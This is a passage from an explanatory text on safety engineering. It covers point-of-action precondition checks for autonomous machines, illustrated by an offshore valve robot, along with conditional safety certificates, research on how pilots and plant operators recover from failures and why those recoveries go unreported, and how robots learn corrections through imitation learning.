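| Little or none | Exact action rule | Close valve 12 before removing the filter |
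| Limited | Action rule with some latitude | Close valve 12, and drain the pipe if needed |
| Several actions could be right, depending on new information | Process rule | Measure the pressure, then agree on the order of steps with the control room |
| High, and nobody can reduce it beforehand | Goal rule | Protect people before equipment |

Writing more exact rules does not remove the uncertainty. Hale, Borys and Adams observe in *Safety regulation* that the more precisely a rule specifies an action, the more exceptions it has, and that following the rule in those cases may be dangerous. After an accident, organisations tend to add another detailed rule for that case, so the rule book grows. Rules that state a goal instead of an action have fewer exceptions, but they need people with the time, competence and authority to decide how to meet the goal.

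American aviation law combines the two approaches. Pilots must follow detailed rules, but the federal regulation *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) lets a pilot depart from any of the general flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action. The pilot may deviate only as far as the emergency requires, and must send the aviation authority a written report if it asks for one. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance.

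The equivalent rule for small drones, eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*, also lets the human remote pilot break a rule in an emergency, but it doesn't let the drone's software do so on its own judgement. Designers of autonomous machines therefore have to write the permitted exceptions in advance or arrange for a person to decide.

### Steps that carry their own conditions

One of the weaknesses that Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues list for model 1 is that it treats operators as "dumb robots". An actual robot usually deserves the description, because it will carry out a step in the wrong situation unless its software tests the situation first. A *point-of-action check* is such a test, made immediately before the step. To make one possible, designers attach three things to each step:

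- *preconditions*, which must hold before the step starts
- *conditions that must hold throughout*, which the machine monitors until the step ends
- an *expected result*, which the machine compares with what happened

A machine can rarely be certain that a precondition holds. Let *p* be the probability, given the machine's evidence, that all the preconditions hold now. Let *aᵢ* be the age of the evidence for condition *i*, counted up to the moment the machine acts, and *Aᵢ* the maximum age that the designers allow. The machine carries out the step only if

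*p* ≥ *θ* and *aᵢ* ≤ *Aᵢ* for every condition *i*

The confidence threshold *θ* should depend on how bad an error would be. Suppose that acting when a precondition is false causes a loss *L*, and that waiting when all of them are true causes a smaller loss *D* through delay. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L* from acting and *pD* from waiting. Acting is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *L*/(*L* + *D*)

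so this fraction can serve as *θ*. If an error is 999 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 0.999. A robot that might only spill some water could use a much lower one.

When a procedure has several preconditions, the machine needs high confidence in each. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual chances, whether or not they are independent. For five preconditions, that chance stays within a limit of 0.001 if each has at most a 0.0002 chance of being false.

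### Opening a valve offshore

Imagine a robot on an offshore gas platform that has to open a valve and let gas into a pipe after a repair. If the drain on the pipe is still open, gas will escape onto the deck. The designers set the threshold at 0.999 and list five preconditions:

| Precondition | Evidence | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| This is the right valve | The camera reads its tag, and the robot's position matches the map | 10 minutes |
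| The repair crew has finished | The control room has closed the work permit | 1 minute |
| The drain is closed | A position sensor on the drain | 30 seconds |
| The supply pressure is below 20 bar | A pressure gauge | 10 seconds |
| Nobody is within 5 metres | Radar | 3 seconds |

The valve takes 20 seconds to open fully. Throughout that time, nobody may come within 5 metres and gas readings must stay below the alarm level. The pressure in the repaired pipe is expected to come within 1 bar of the supply pressure in two minutes.

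**The check passes.** At 10:00 the robot has fresh evidence for all five preconditions, and their chances of being false add up to 0.0008. That is below the allowance of 0.001, so the robot opens the valve. The pressure rises as expected within 90 seconds.

**The check blocks the step.** At noon the robot arrives at a second repaired pipe. The drain sensor last reported "closed", but that report is 40 minutes old because the sensor's radio link has failed. The report is past the age limit, so the robot leaves the valve shut and asks the control room for help. A technician finds that the crew opened the drain half an hour ago to flush the pipe. The reading was correct when the sensor sent it, and without the age limit the robot would have relied on it.

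**The situation can change after the check.** At 14:20:00, at a third pipe, the radar sweeps the area and finds nobody. The other evidence is also good, so one second later the check passes and the robot sends the command to open the valve. Half a second after that, a technician walks through a door beside the pipe. When the valve starts to move at 14:20:02, the radar reading is two seconds old and still within its age limit, but the area is no longer empty.

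#### The gap between check and action

Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. A stricter confidence threshold would not have prevented it, because the evidence was correct when the radar collected it.

The three-second limit for the radar comes from an estimate of how often people enter. Suppose somebody walks into the area once every ten hours (36,000 seconds) on average. A clear radar reading has a 0.0001 chance of being wrong from the start, which leaves 0.0001 of the allowance for somebody arriving afterwards. The chance of an arrival reaches that level after 0.0001 × 36,000 = 3.6 seconds, which the designers round down to three. The chance that somebody walks in during a single three-second gap is under 0.0001, but over 1,000 valve openings the chance of this happening at least once is about 8%.

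Designers can shorten the gap by checking the fastest-changing condition last. With a gap of 0.3 seconds, the chance over 1,000 openings falls to about 0.8%. They can also stop the condition from changing, for example by having the robot lock the door before the radar sweep and unlock it after the valve has opened. Locking is the stronger measure, but it must not trap anyone who needs to escape.

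Neither measure covers the 20 seconds in which the valve is moving, so the robot also has to monitor the conditions that must hold throughout. In the third case, the next radar sweep, at 14:20:03, detects the technician one second after the valve starts moving, and the robot closes it again. The point-of-action check is prevention, and closing the valve is recovery from what that check missed. The robot can recover here because the valve can move back. A crane cannot undo dropping its load, nor can a software agent undo sending a confidential email, so such steps need more protection beforehand.

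#### What counts as evidence that nobody is there?

The hardest precondition in the list to check may be the absence of people. Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues (2022) point out in *Millimeter-wave Foresight Sensing for Safety and Resilience in Autonomous Operations* that a robot's cameras and lidar cannot see through a door or a wall, so a robot that can open a door may be unable to tell whether doing so is safe. They mounted a radar on a two-armed wheeled robot and kept the robot still in a laboratory. A person stood one to four metres in front of it, and then a sheet of aluminium replaced the person. The two produced different signals, and in other tests the radar detected objects through walls.

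These results make the radar a plausible sensor for the task, but they do not give a probability for the formula, because a person standing alone in front of a radar is easier to detect than a technician crouching among steel pipes.

The probability also depends on how often people are present. Suppose somebody is near the valve on 100 of 10,000 visits and the radar misses 1% of people. It then gives one wrong clear reading and 9,900 correct ones, so about one clear reading in 10,000 is wrong, which matches the figure of 0.0001. If the platform gets busier and somebody is near the valve on half the visits, about one clear reading in 100 is wrong, although the radar has not changed.

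### Conditional safety certificates

The valve robot depends on a drain sensor and a valve motor that other companies may have made. Its designers cannot test every combination of equipment in advance, and a machine that connects to new equipment in the field has the same problem. Trapp (2015), in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, describes a solution called *conditional safety certificates*, or ConSerts. Each component carries a certificate in a form that software can evaluate. The component guarantees a safety property only if two kinds of condition hold:

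- *Demands* are properties that other components must guarantee to it.
- *Runtime evidence* consists of facts that the equipment has to check for itself during operation, such as whether a safety function still works.

Trapp's worked example is a round baler, a farm machine that rolls hay into bales while a tractor pulls it. The baler can send commands that control the tractor's speed and steering. A wrong command could start the tractor moving while somebody is standing in front of it, so the two machines have to establish what they can rely on before the tractor accepts any commands.

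The baler's certificate begins with an *invariant*, which must hold for anything beyond the minimum guarantee. The invariant requires evidence that both machines comply with ISOBUS, the standard for connecting farm equipment, that the baler has passed a self-check, and that the two machines can work together. Write *I* for this invariant. The strongest guarantee, *G*, then has the form

*G* = *I* AND (*X* OR (*S* AND *V* AND *P* AND *R*))

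Here *S*, *V* and *P* are demands about the steering commands, the speed commands and the engagement of the shaft through which the tractor powers the baler, respectively. *R* is runtime evidence that the safety function prohibiting operation at a standstill still works. *X* is an alternative set of conditions that the example does not specify.

If *G* is true, the baler guarantees its service at performance level c on the scale that agricultural standards use for confidence in a safety function. It guarantees at the stricter level d that it will not make a stationary tractor accelerate. If the standstill function fails its check and *X* is also false, *G* becomes false, and the software checks the next-best guarantee in the certificate. If every one fails, only the *default guarantee* remains. For the baler, this includes no level of safety, so nobody may use the automatic control where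 safety depends on it. The tractor compares the guarantee it receives with its own demands and accepts or rejects the connection.

The demands can be precise. For example, a tractor might accept acceleration commands only from a machine guaranteed to keep them within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value.

Certificates also leave a gap between check and action. The machines evaluate the certificates when they connect and again whenever the combination changes. They can monitor some runtime evidence continuously, but they check other evidence, such as whether two services are independent, only at those times. To test independence, the software lists everything each service relies on and looks for a common element. Two position services that both depend on one satellite receiver would fail this test. If a fault later makes two services depend on the same part without changing the recorded structure,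 the machines may continue to rely on an outdated result.

Trapp deliberately limits the machines to selecting among pre-approved certificate variants. Engineers complete almost all of the safety analysis beforehand. This makes the result easy to compute and audit, but the machines' makers must first agree on a common vocabulary of services and failures. A baler and a tractor that follow different standards cannot use the method.

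### Safety cases that change during operation

A certificate contains the conclusion of a safety argument, while the reasons are in the safety case behind it. Some of those reasons are estimates that can turn out to be wrong. The case for the valve robot, for example, relies on an estimate that somebody enters the area once every ten hours. UL 4600 requires tracking safety indicators. Trapp suggests going further and giving machines a model of the safety case that they can evaluate themselves. They would update its failure rates from current data and from the experience of a whole fleet. He described this as first steps, and built the simpler certificates first.

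Updating the estimate can change what the robot may do. Suppose the platform starts a large maintenance project and the door sensors record one entry an hour. The permitted age of a radar reading then falls from 3.6 seconds to 0.36 seconds. The radar sweeps only once every three seconds, so the robot can no longer rely on it alone. The operator has to lock the door during each opening or install a faster sensor. If engineers reviewed the safety case only once a year, the robot might work under the old limit for months.

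When a machine updates its own limits, it seems sensible to let it tighten them immediately but to require an engineer's approval before it loosens them. If the door sensors record no entries for a month, the area may be quiet or the sensors may be broken. A machine that loosened its limits in response could become less careful because of a fault. A stricter limit can also do harm if it stops the machine in a dangerous place, so the engineers have to decide beforehand what the machine does when it can no longer meet the limit.

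### Language models as authors and checkers

Somebody has to write the preconditions, and a platform may have thousands of procedures in manuals, permits and shift notes. Language models can draft preconditions from these documents and compare a procedure with the latest shift notes to find conditions that have changed. For example, a model could flag an instruction in the manual for the robot to check a drain that the crew replaced last week.

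People are more likely to notice when a robot's model adds an unnecessary condition than when it omits a necessary one. The unnecessary condition sometimes stops the robot for no good reason, so somebody investigates. If a necessary condition is missing, the robot works normally until that condition is false. A useful test of the model would therefore count omissions separately instead of reporting one accuracy figure.

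A second model can review the first one's drafts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts lack a necessary condition and the reviewer finds 40 of them. But if the condition is missing because the manual never mentions it, and both models work from the manual, the reviewer may find none. An engineer who knows the platform, or a simulation of the pipe, is a more independent check.

The model also does not need to run when the robot acts. Once an engineer has approved the conditions, a short conventional program can compare the readings with the limits, and it will give the same result for the same readings. The same reasoning supports the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend around learned components. It makes more sense to use a language model in the final decision when no sensor measures a condition directly, such as whether a handwritten note on the valve means "do not open". The model should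 then be able to block the step but not override the other checks.

### Blind spots, delays and automatic approval

A check can test only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Cruise's designers could have given the pull-over manoeuvre a long list of preconditions and still left out a check for a person underneath the car. Better drafting can only partly solve this problem. The people who do the work should help write the rules, because they may know some of the missing conditions. Grote recommends involving them for a different reason, that people follow rules more willingly when they have helped to make them. She also notes that organisations rarely track how their staff recover from difficult situations, so they seldom learn which departures from the rules worked.

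Comparing the actual result with the expected one offers some protection against conditions that nobody listed. If the pressure in the repaired pipe rises too slowly, the robot can close the valve without knowing whether the cause is an open drain, a cracked weld or a tool that the crew left inside. The robot discovers the problem only after some gas has entered the pipe, so the comparison helps most when the step starts gradually and the robot can reverse it.

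Checks also take time, and the Halifax pilots had little of it. The threshold formula accounts for this through *D*, the harm from delay. Suppose that the valve supplies water to a fire, so that waiting does 100 times as much harm as usual. The threshold then falls from 0.999 to 999/1,099, or about 0.91, and the robot may act on weaker evidence. Designers should work out such emergency thresholds in advance, because *L* and *D* are hard to estimate during a fire. They can also save time by choosing the order of the checks. The robot can identify the valve while it waits for the permit, because the valve's identity will not change, and leave only the radar check for the last moment.

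The third problem arises when a person has to confirm a condition as part of the check. After approving the same request hundreds of times without incident, people may approve it without looking. Dekker's account of aircraft maintenance shows how a confirmation can lose its meaning even among conscientious staff. Supervisors took a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic had followed the procedure, but to the mechanics it meant that they had finished the job despite the shortage of time and parts.

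More confirmations would probably make this worse. A machine should measure whatever it can and ask a person only about the rest, with questions that require the person to observe something. A technician can press a button marked "pressure OK" from habit, but must at least find a number if asked to enter the reading on a pressure gauge. Some people will still copy yesterday's figure, and the machine can catch a few of them by comparing the entry with its own gauge.

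Staff also need a legitimate way to override a check that is wrong, or they will find a hidden one, as the Dutch squadron did. The pilots' emergency rule is a good model. A technician could state a reason, override the drain check for one valve opening, and explain the override to a supervisor afterwards. If technicians override the same check twenty times in a month, the engineers know which condition to examine first.

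## How much do people recover from today, and why is so little of it recorded?

Most of the adjustments people make at work go unrecorded. A technician who overrides a faulty check and explains why leaves a record that engineers can use, but when a pilot slows down early because the aircraft ahead is slow and the flight lands normally, nobody writes anything down. As a result, nobody has a reliable count of how often people recover from failures, even in aviation, which keeps better records than most industries.

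The missing count of recoveries matters when a company wants to replace people with machines. In its 2016 plan for flying taxis, Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. In the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object that this reasoning is based on the accidents people cause and omits those they prevent. They argue that any estimate of an autonomous aircraft's safety is incomplete until its designers know how pilots contribute to safety.

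### What crews deal with on a normal flight

The most widely quoted figure is that crews deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of flights. It comes from *Line Operations Safety Audits* (LOSA), in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights and note threats, errors and how the crew handled them. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG, a group of American regulators and industry experts that reported in 2013, received summaries of 9,155 such flights from around the world. The observers also noted bad weather as a threat on almost 60% of these flights. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had originally entered it in the flight computer.

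These percentages describe what crews faced, but not how close any flight came to an accident. A malfunction can be a failed engine or a faulty gauge with a working one beside it. The weather category covers everything from poor visibility to thunderstorms without separating them by severity.

In January 2008, both engines of a Boeing 777 lost thrust at low height on the final approach to Heathrow. No crew had faced this situation before. The pilots kept the aircraft under control, and it hit the ground with its wings level. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group concluded that the aviation system depends on pilots to reduce risk in this way, and that investigators rarely collect data on what pilots do well.

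### What pilots and controllers told NASA

To find out what people do on ordinary days, Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe a specific unplanned or unexpected event. They also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers with tower experience for about 45 minutes each. The controllers, who had worked for 33 years on average, also filled in a questionnaire and discussed their strategies in groups of four.

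The researchers were looking for *resilient performance*, meaning the anticipating, monitoring and adjusting by which people keep an operation safe through disturbances. They sorted what they heard into four abilities and identified 17 strategies, including these:

| Ability | Strategy | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Prepare another plan and decide what will trigger it | Being ready to break off a landing if the aircraft ahead does not leave the runway |
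| Monitor | Look for signs that the current plan will stop working | Judging another crew's stress and experience from their voices |
| Respond | Change priorities to suit the time available | Shortening or postponing tasks when the pace of work changes |
| Learn | Share information that others can use | Reporting a bird strike over the shared radio frequency |

Reporting the bird strike gave a busy crew another task and did not help their own aircraft. But the pilots behind them could act on the warning immediately, and controllers could pass it on.

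Only part of this is recovery. A crew that climbs away from an occupied runway is recovering from a failure, but its earlier preparation to break off the landing was prevention. The same skill often serves both purposes, because a crew that has prepared the alternative can switch to it sooner.

Ten of the 12 controllers estimated that they showed resilient performance at least once per session, and a controller works several sessions in an eight-hour shift. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified, and seven of those nine said they did so at least daily.

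These estimates are probably less reliable than they look. The controllers had just attended a presentation on the principles of resilience, which may have encouraged them to recognise it in their own work. All twelve were veterans, who may differ from the controllers now in training. The researchers recruited whichever pilots were available and willing, and did not ask them how often the events occurred. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the kinds of adjustment people make, but weak evidence of their frequency.

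### Traces in the flight data

Airlines record hundreds of measurements during each flight. Holbrook and colleagues searched such recordings for signs of two strategies from the interviews: acting before a margin runs out, and postponing a task until there is time for it.

To find pilots acting early, the researchers studied aircraft at risk of descending through 1,000 feet too fast, which airlines treat as a sign of an unstable approach. They took 500 flights where this had happened and 500 where it had not. A neural network used 60 measurements, selected from 300, to estimate throughout the descent how likely the aircraft was to end up too fast. The researchers then searched the second group for moments when the estimate rose above 0.5 and fell again, which might mean that the pilot had corrected something.

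On one of these flights, the crew selected a lower target speed, the nose rose slightly, and the aircraft slowed. On another, the pilot descended less steeply and the speed stopped increasing. In both cases the risk estimate dropped.

The two flights show that early corrections can leave a trace, but not how common such corrections are. The estimate also can't be applied to ordinary traffic without recalibration, because half of the flights in the sample had ended too fast, and a network trained on them would overestimate the danger on a typical flight.

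For the other strategy, the researchers studied 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to check that they work, but each crew chooses when to do it. No crew did it before starting to taxi. In 478 cases (48.8%), the crew made the check at the same right-angle turn, and 67.7% of crews made it either there or at one of four other turns.

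At the turn where pilots most often did the check, the crew can probably see the runway and the queue for it, and only one plausible route remains. The researchers infer that pilots were saving the check for a moment when they had little else to do. They may be right, but a habit passed on in training would produce the same pattern. The researchers suggest interviewing pilots who use the airport to find out.

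### The ratio of 157,000 to one

If crews deal with malfunctions on a fifth of all flights and accidents are very rare, successful interventions must vastly outnumber fatal mistakes. Holbrook (2021), in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, puts numbers on this comparison. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's commercial jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. Earlier research had linked human error to 70–80% of accidents, and he uses the higher figure:

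- interventions: 0.20 × 244 million ≈ 48.8 million
- accidents linked to human error: 0.80 × 388 ≈ 310
- ratio: 48.8 million / 310 ≈ 157,000

| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to human action | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not linked to human action | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Investigators study the accidents closely, but the 48.8 million successful interventions remain poorly understood. NASA's team repeated the ratio for airline pilots in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, an American pilots' union. The union campaigns against flying airliners with fewer pilots, so the figure is also relevant to a dispute about jobs and regulation.

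The arithmetic is correct, but it is easy to read too much into the result. An intervention is not an accident averted. The crew with the faulty gauge has intervened if it switches to the other gauge, though the flight might have ended safely anyway. Let *q* be the share of interventions without which there would have been an accident. The number of accidents averted is then 48.8 million × *q*:

| Share of interventions that averted an accident | Accidents averted | Averted for each accident linked to human error |
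|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

Nobody has measured *q*, but the table lets us read the ratio more usefully, as a break-even point. If more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have ended in an accident without the crew, pilots avert more accidents by handling malfunctions than they contribute to through error. The true rate seems very likely to be higher than that, because some malfunctions are engine failures, and an airliner could easily crash if its crew ignored one. But the margin could be anywhere from slight to enormous.

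The ratio also includes every intervention, however small, but includes an error only if it ended in an accident. Observers on normal flights record many harmless errors, and a fair comparison would either include those errors or leave out the harmless malfunctions.

Holbrook's version also words the finding more strongly than the original. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG wrote that malfunctions "were noted to be a threat" on 20% of normal flights. In Holbrook's version, pilots "intervene to manage" them. The difference is small if every noted threat needed a response, but crews may sometimes have only had to monitor the problem.

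*Operations. A Wholistic View*, a presentation by another NASA researcher, Barshi (2023), rebuilds the table step by step and then rejects two of its assumptions. Barshi says that human limitations lie behind all accidents, including the limitations of the people who design and maintain aircraft, and that pilots intervene in some way on every flight. If both corrections are right, the ratio becomes 244 million to 388, or about 629,000 to one. This is the number of flights per accident. It would be the same however skilled the pilots were, so it doesn't measure their contribution.

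An aircraft without pilots would still have software that handled many malfunctions. Whether that software should replace the crew depends on how many malfunctions it would handle worse than a crew, how many it would handle better, and which new failures it would introduce. Engineers can't work this out from *q* alone, even if they know it precisely. They also need to know what crews did on particular flights and why.

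### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Procedures describe *work-as-imagined*, the job as its planners expect it to go, while *work-as-done* is the job as people carry it out. Stewart, Matthews and others, cited by Holbrook and colleagues, measured the difference for flights into 32 American airports. Major airports publish arrival routes that specify an aircraft's path, height and speed as it descends. The researchers compared these routes with the tracks of more than 10 million flights. They counted a flight as compliant if it stayed within a mile of the route's centre line and within 300 feet of each height restriction. Only 12.4% of flights complied for the whole route.

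The tracks alone do not show why the other 87.6% left the published route. Some crews may have been avoiding a storm and others may have accepted a shortcut from a controller, so it would be wrong to count them all as recoveries. But the figure supports Dekker's warning about blaming accidents on broken procedures. If investigators found that the aircraft had left the published route in 88 of 100 incidents, that would be about the usual rate, but they would need data on flights that went well to know this.

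Records that leave out successful work can also mislead people who design or run autonomous machines. Suppose mobile robots carry shelves through a warehouse and stop whenever something blocks the way. Loose packing straps often hang into the aisles. The staff have learned to tuck a strap back when they see a robot coming, and they do this about 200 times a day. They miss another 40, and each time a robot stops until somebody moves the strap. For one such stop, the robot's log records an obstacle at 14:02:10 and a clear path at 14:02:18.

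These logs are accurate, but they don't record the work of the people who kept the aisles clear. An engineer could therefore conclude that the robots meet 40 obstacles a day and that most disappear within seconds. If the company then runs the warehouse at night without staff, the robots may meet 240 straps, and the first one to block a main aisle will stay there until morning.

### Why recoveries leave so few records

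Most reporting systems collect reports only after something goes wrong. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* explains that airlines have traditionally learned about incidents from written reports, usually by a pilot. The forms also focus more on the problem than on the response. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's voluntary scheme for pilots, controllers and others, has 14 categories for the type of anomaly, 17 for the primary problem and 16 for contributing problems. It has only four for a controller's response: issuing an advisory or alert, issuing a new clearance, providing assistance, or separating traffic.

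Holbrook and colleagues asked their 12 controllers what else belonged on the list, and the controllers suggested 16 more actions, such as verifying a pilot's intentions and adjusting the flow of traffic before a problem developed. All 12 had filed safety reports, but none had used one to describe what they had done well.

A better form would only partly help, because people tend to see adjusting as ordinary work. The controllers said that handling routine disturbances was "what they get paid to do". They thought colleagues might report something extraordinary, like talking a novice pilot down through cloud, but would be reluctant to report anything less. A database of such reports would therefore contain a few rescues and almost none of the small adjustments that prevent emergencies.

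Some skilled actions are also hard to put into words. Pilots told NASA that they noticed changes in the feel of the controls or the pace of an operation. An experienced pilot can act on such a cue in a second or two without naming it, and may forget it by the end of the flight. People also reconstruct events when they remember them, so a later account can be more orderly than the decision was.

Instruments don't rely on anyone's memory, but they record what people did, not why. A recorder can show that an aircraft flew faster than usual early in its descent, but only the pilot can explain whether this was deliberate or a lapse of attention. Pilots sometimes trade height for speed when they expect to slow down quickly later by lowering the landing gear and flaps.

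Fear of blame can keep people from giving that explanation. Van der Schaaf and Kanse reviewed earlier research in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* and found that people withheld reports because they expected punishment or embarrassment, thought managers would do nothing, accepted incidents as part of the job, or found reporting too much trouble. It is especially easy to keep quiet about recovering from one's own mistake, because if nobody else saw the mistake and it had no consequences, a report would be the only evidence against the person.

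Protecting people from blame can limit what researchers learn. A large American database that combines aviation safety records removes the airline and the time of the flight from much of its data. This makes the records harder to use against a pilot, but it also prevents analysts from reliably matching a pilot's explanation of their actions with the recording of the same flight.

### Thirty-three recoveries at a chemical plant

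Even a well-run reporting system can miss people's own errors. A chemical plant in the Netherlands with 200 employees had a scheme for reporting near misses, which are events that would have caused harm had circumstances or somebody's response been slightly different. The scheme had run for about seven years, guaranteed freedom from punishment and received an average of two reports a day. Yet when van der Schaaf and Kanse reanalysed 50 reports, they found very few in which people described their own errors.

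The researchers asked the operators on one of the plant's five shifts to keep a confidential diary for 15 working days. Whenever operators realised they had recovered from one of their own errors, they filled in a short form on what had happened, what it could have led to and how they had put it right. The form also asked whether they would normally have reported the event, and why. Operators gave their reasons in their own words, not from a list.

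Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part and described 33 recoveries. They would have reported only three to the plant's scheme. They gave no reason for not reporting five of the others, and the researchers identified 32 reasons in the remaining 25 cases. Two people independently sorted the reasons into six categories and agreed on 28 of the 32.

The operators wrote that the confusing situation was already well known, that the scheme was not meant for such events, that they had corrected the mistake themselves, or that it had no consequences. A few gave practical reasons, such as being too busy. None mentioned fear or shame, although some managers and safety staff had expected that to be a main reason.

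On average, the operators judged that the unreported events could have done as much harm as the incidents people normally reported. But only five of the 33 recoveries caused any loss, all of it minor: three delays, one repair bill and one loss of production or quality. Among the 50 reported events, 20 led to minor repair costs and in 14 the hazard persisted for a significant time. The operators apparently decided what to report based on what had actually happened, giving very little weight to what could have happened.

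If the 21 operators each worked all 15 days, they recorded about one recovery for every ten shifts. The true number is probably higher, since people don't record errors they never notice or are too busy to write down, and the diary covered only recoveries from their own mistakes. The operators all came from one shift at one plant, so the results cannot show how people behave elsewhere. The absence of fear may reflect this plant's good reporting culture and the researchers' promise of confidentiality. Operators who were afraid of blame may also have left their mistakes out of the diary.

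The thesis *Recovery uncovered* (2004) drew on five studies in the chemical industry to describe what people do after a failure. They always detect it first. Then they may look for an explanation, take countermeasures or do both, in either order, and they sometimes return to an earlier step. For example, an operator may close a valve before working out why the pressure rose. Early detection, teamwork, communication and detailed knowledge of the process all made recovery easier. A report that contains only the final cause and fix leaves out most of this sequence.

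### Watching normal work

Trained observers can record events that nobody would report. The 9,155 audited flights, for example, included unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside the limits for a steady descent to the runway. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG, crews landed safely and within all limits in 87% of these cases, and safely but outside some limit in another 10%. They broke off the approach and climbed away in the remaining 3%.

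Climbing away is the standard recovery, but 98% of those climbs also exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Accident reports alone would not have shown how often crews perform this manoeuvre imperfectly. Airlines can respond by having crews practise it more often in simulators.

Readers could also draw the wrong lesson from the same figures. A pilot who continues an unstable approach and lands safely has not necessarily made a good decision. Holbrook and colleagues warn that existing classifications tend not to distinguish good behaviour from good outcomes. One list of positive actions, for instance, includes rejecting a take-off, which at high speed can be more dangerous than continuing. Observers therefore need to judge a decision by what the crew knew at the time.

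LOSA observers look first for threats and errors, so they may not record an action that keeps a threat from appearing. Air traffic services in the United Kingdom and Ireland have tried a survey that looks first for good practice. Its observers look at five habits of controllers, including how they scan their displays, how actively they listen and whether they leave a margin for other people's mistakes. In 2019 the method was still new and not widely used.

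It is unclear how much an observer's form changes what they notice. Holbrook planned to test this by showing observers the same videos of simulated arrivals. Some would use the LOSA method, and others would use an American Airlines method that focuses on how crews make things go right. If the two groups recorded different behaviour, part of what airlines know about their crews would depend on which form their observers used.

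Such surveys are expensive because an expert has to be present for the whole flight. People may also work more carefully when somebody is watching, and observers can only guess at a pilot's reasons unless they ask.

### Replaying the flight

Researchers can recover the reasons by replaying a recorded flight to its pilot soon afterwards, stopping at each change of speed or course to ask what prompted it. The recording supplies the order and timing of events, so the pilot needs to remember only the thinking behind them. At Barcelona, this could show whether crews chose the popular turn because they had time there or because an instructor had taught them to.

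The main weakness of replaying flights with pilots is hindsight. A pilot who knows the flight ended well may give a sensible reason for an action that was really a guess. Researchers can reduce this problem by pausing the replay before each action and asking what the pilot expected to happen next. They should also replay some randomly chosen flights, because replaying only alarming ones would repeat the bias of incident reports.

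### Searching the reports that already exist

Voluntary reports often describe recoveries, but nobody has extracted these descriptions. Holbrook illustrates this with a report from the crew of an Airbus A320-series aircraft that descended below its assigned altitude of 24,000 feet while they were discussing a possible runway change. They stopped the descent at 23,600 feet. When the controller asked about their altitude, they answered that they were busy controlling it and would call back.

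A conventional analysis would list distraction, high workload and a loss of awareness. Holbrook marks these in the report, along with what the crew did well. They had briefed each other on what to expect, noticed the change, and put controlling the aircraft ahead of a conversation. Only the coding scheme was new, since the report already contained all of this information.

Hand-coding one report doesn't establish whether different analysts would mark the same passages. Volume is also a problem, because NASA's scheme received an average of 1,964 reports a week in 2018, or about 102,000 a year. At ten minutes each, reading a year's reports would take about 17,000 hours. Holbrook and colleagues recommended automated text analysis because of this volume, and language models can now process that many reports quickly.

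Analysts can't find recoveries that people never reported, however fast they read the reports. At the Dutch plant, 30 of the 33 recoveries were missing from the near-miss database. Reports also don't give reliable rates, because a type of event may appear often simply because people are willing to report it. Analysts can use the reports to discover which kinds of recovery exist, but they need observers or flight recordings to find out how common each kind is.

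In a 2024 article published by ALPA, NASA's team reported that it was developing methods to find patterns across several kinds of safety data. The team still described the pilots' routine contribution to safety as "largely unstudied and underrecognized", five years after the interviews.

Combining the methods would probably help more than perfecting any one of them. An airline could pick 100 ordinary flights at random each month, replay the main decisions with the crews and store their explanations with the recordings. An independent body could link each explanation to its recording, then remove names and flight times so that researchers could study the two together without managers being able to trace the pilot. Crews would still need some assurance that nobody would use a candid explanation to punish them or to argue that a machine could do their job.

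## Can machines learn to recover from what people do?

Many robots learn by *imitation*. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from the camera images. The trained network is the robot's policy. Operators usually try to demonstrate the task without mistakes, so the robot gets few examples of how to correct one.

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found that only 3.68% of the episodes contained a recovery.

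### Why small errors grow

Suppose a robot arm has learned from demonstrations to lift a cup and put it on a shelf. On one attempt it grips the cup too near the rim, and the cup tilts. The cup never tilted in the demonstrations, so the policy has no good example to follow, and its next movement may tilt the cup further, a problem engineers call *compounding error*.

The time a robot spends off the demonstrated path can grow quickly with the length of the task. Let *T* be the number of steps and *ε* the probability, at each step, that the robot leaves the path. If it never returns, it spends about *εT*²/2 steps off the path on average, as long as *εT* is small. With *ε* = 0.001, that is about 5 steps in a task of 100 steps and 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the time off the path. If the robot can return within five steps, it spends only about 5*εT* steps off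 the path, which is half a step in the shorter task and one step in the longer one.

More clean demonstrations can lower *ε*, but they don't teach the robot to return.

### Learning from corrections

The standard remedy is a method called DAgger, in which the robot makes its own mistakes and an expert supplies the right action for each. People find it hard to name the right joint movements while they watch, so a later version, HG-DAgger, lets them take the controls:

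1. Engineers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. The policy runs the robot while a person watches.
3. When the robot errs, or seems about to, the person takes over and puts it right.
4. Engineers add the person's actions, and the images that go with them, to the training data.
5. They retrain the policy on all the data and return to step 2.

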